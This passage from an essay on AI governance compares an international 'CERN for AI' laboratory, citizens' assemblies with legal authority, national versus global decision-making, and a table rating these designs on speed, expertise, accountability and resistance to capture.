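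Supporters of an international laboratory hope to avoid giving one government that much power. They often call the proposed laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the council that approves CERN's programme and budget. CERN does no military work and publishes its results.

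A laboratory like this could do research alongside the companies. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, in which an international consortium would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. That would end the race between companies and the pressure to cut corners. But it would leave no rival to expose the consortium's mistakes, and whoever controlled it would control the world's most capable AI. A thief or hostile insider would have to get past security in only one place.

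Supporters answer that a handful of companies already hold this power, and that a council of governments could at least require several countries to agree before the laboratory trained or used a model. Much depends on the voting rule. The United States could decide everything alone if votes were proportional to contributions and it paid 60% of the budget, but it would have little reason to give up its lead and join if each country had one vote. CERN's members accepted equal votes, but its particle research gave none of them a military advantage over the others.

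### Citizens' assemblies with authority

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who study a question and make recommendations or decisions. Landemore and Tasioulas want such assemblies to hold AI companies to account. They argue that OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023 partly because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four directors had decided to remove him and gave only a vague explanation. An assembly would have a better claim to represent the public.

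Legitimacy alone would not stop a developer's employees from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did. An assembly's orders would need the backing of law, which a legislature could provide as follows:

1. The legislature sets a question, such as the highest risk of mass death that a developer may accept, and passes a law saying what will happen to the answer.
2. Officials invite thousands of people at random, then draw about 150 from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region.
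3. The members are paid to spend several weekends questioning developers and experts who disagree with one another.
4. They vote and publish their reasons.
5. The regulator applies the result unless the legislature votes it down by a fixed date.

Assemblies have seldom had this much authority. One of the most successful, in Ireland, recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The assembly's members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

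Belgium held an assembly on AI in 2024, while chairing meetings of EU governments. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April and recommended how the EU should handle AI. Negotiators had agreed the main text of the AI Act the previous December, so the assembly came too late to shape it. Belgium presented the recommendations as a contribution to EU leaders' priorities for the next five years, but no government had to follow them. The assembly therefore had little more influence than the consultations that companies run.

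The main objection to giving assemblies real power, made by the philosopher Cristina Lafont, is that everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and cannot remove. If 150 strangers decided that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deadly epidemic was acceptable, the rest of the country would have to bear that risk. Landemore replies that everyone has an equal chance of being picked, while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. An equal chance makes the selection fair, but people who are not picked still cannot reverse a bad decision, so the legislature's power to vote it down is essential.

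Whoever writes the question and picks the experts can also steer the result. Developers would certainly try to supply some of the experts.

### National voters and global effects

Americans and EU citizens together make up about a tenth of the world's population. Everyone else would share the risks of frontier models without a vote on either an American licensing law or the AI Act.

A country could respond by extending its rules abroad. Sanders's bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements and measures such as export controls. Export controls might work for a time, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But they would impose an American decision on people who had no part in it, even if it was meant to protect them.

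An agreement between governments would be fairer, and some leading developers say they would welcome one. Bernie Sanders's Senate office reports in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements are easy to make while everyone is waiting for everyone else. A treaty could test them by taking effect only once certain countries had joined, but such a treaty might never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never come into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it still have not.

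President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. But the new Congress can't negotiate a treaty by itself, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote.

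Even a successful treaty would represent governments, some of them unelected. If each country had one vote, a person in Iceland would have more than 3,000 times the weight of a person in India. Choosing representatives by worldwide lottery would treat people more equally. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on climate change recruited 100 people from 49 countries by lottery and presented the participants' conclusions at a UN summit, but governments had no obligation to act on them.

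### Comparing the designs

| | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Fast once it has rules and staff, because it can refuse or withdraw a licence itself | Potentially high, but it has to compete with developers for staff | High, because a legislature sets its limits and developers can appeal to courts | Low to medium, because it depends on a few companies for information |
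| Publicly built AI | Slow, because the government must first pay for computers and train a model | Medium, because its researchers build real models but usually smaller ones | High for its own models, but it has no authority over private ones | Medium, because developers don't control it but it buys chips from the same industry |
| Public ownership or an international laboratory | Slow to set up, then fast, because its managers can halt a project directly | High if the existing researchers stay | Low to medium, because the owner judges its own safety and may keep its work secret | High against shareholders, but low against the governments that run it |
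| Citizens' assembly | Slow, because members need months to learn and deliberate | Low at first, because members are not specialists and rely on the experts they hear | Medium, because members give reasons but voters cannot remove them | Fairly high, because nobody knows the members in advance, though organisers can bias the evidence |

A government could combine several of these institutions. An assembly might recommend a limit on risk, the legislature would enact it, and a regulator would apply it using inspectors trained at a public laboratory. Britain's embryo law developed in a similar way. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit in 1984, Parliament enacted it in 1990, and the licensing authority has applied it since.
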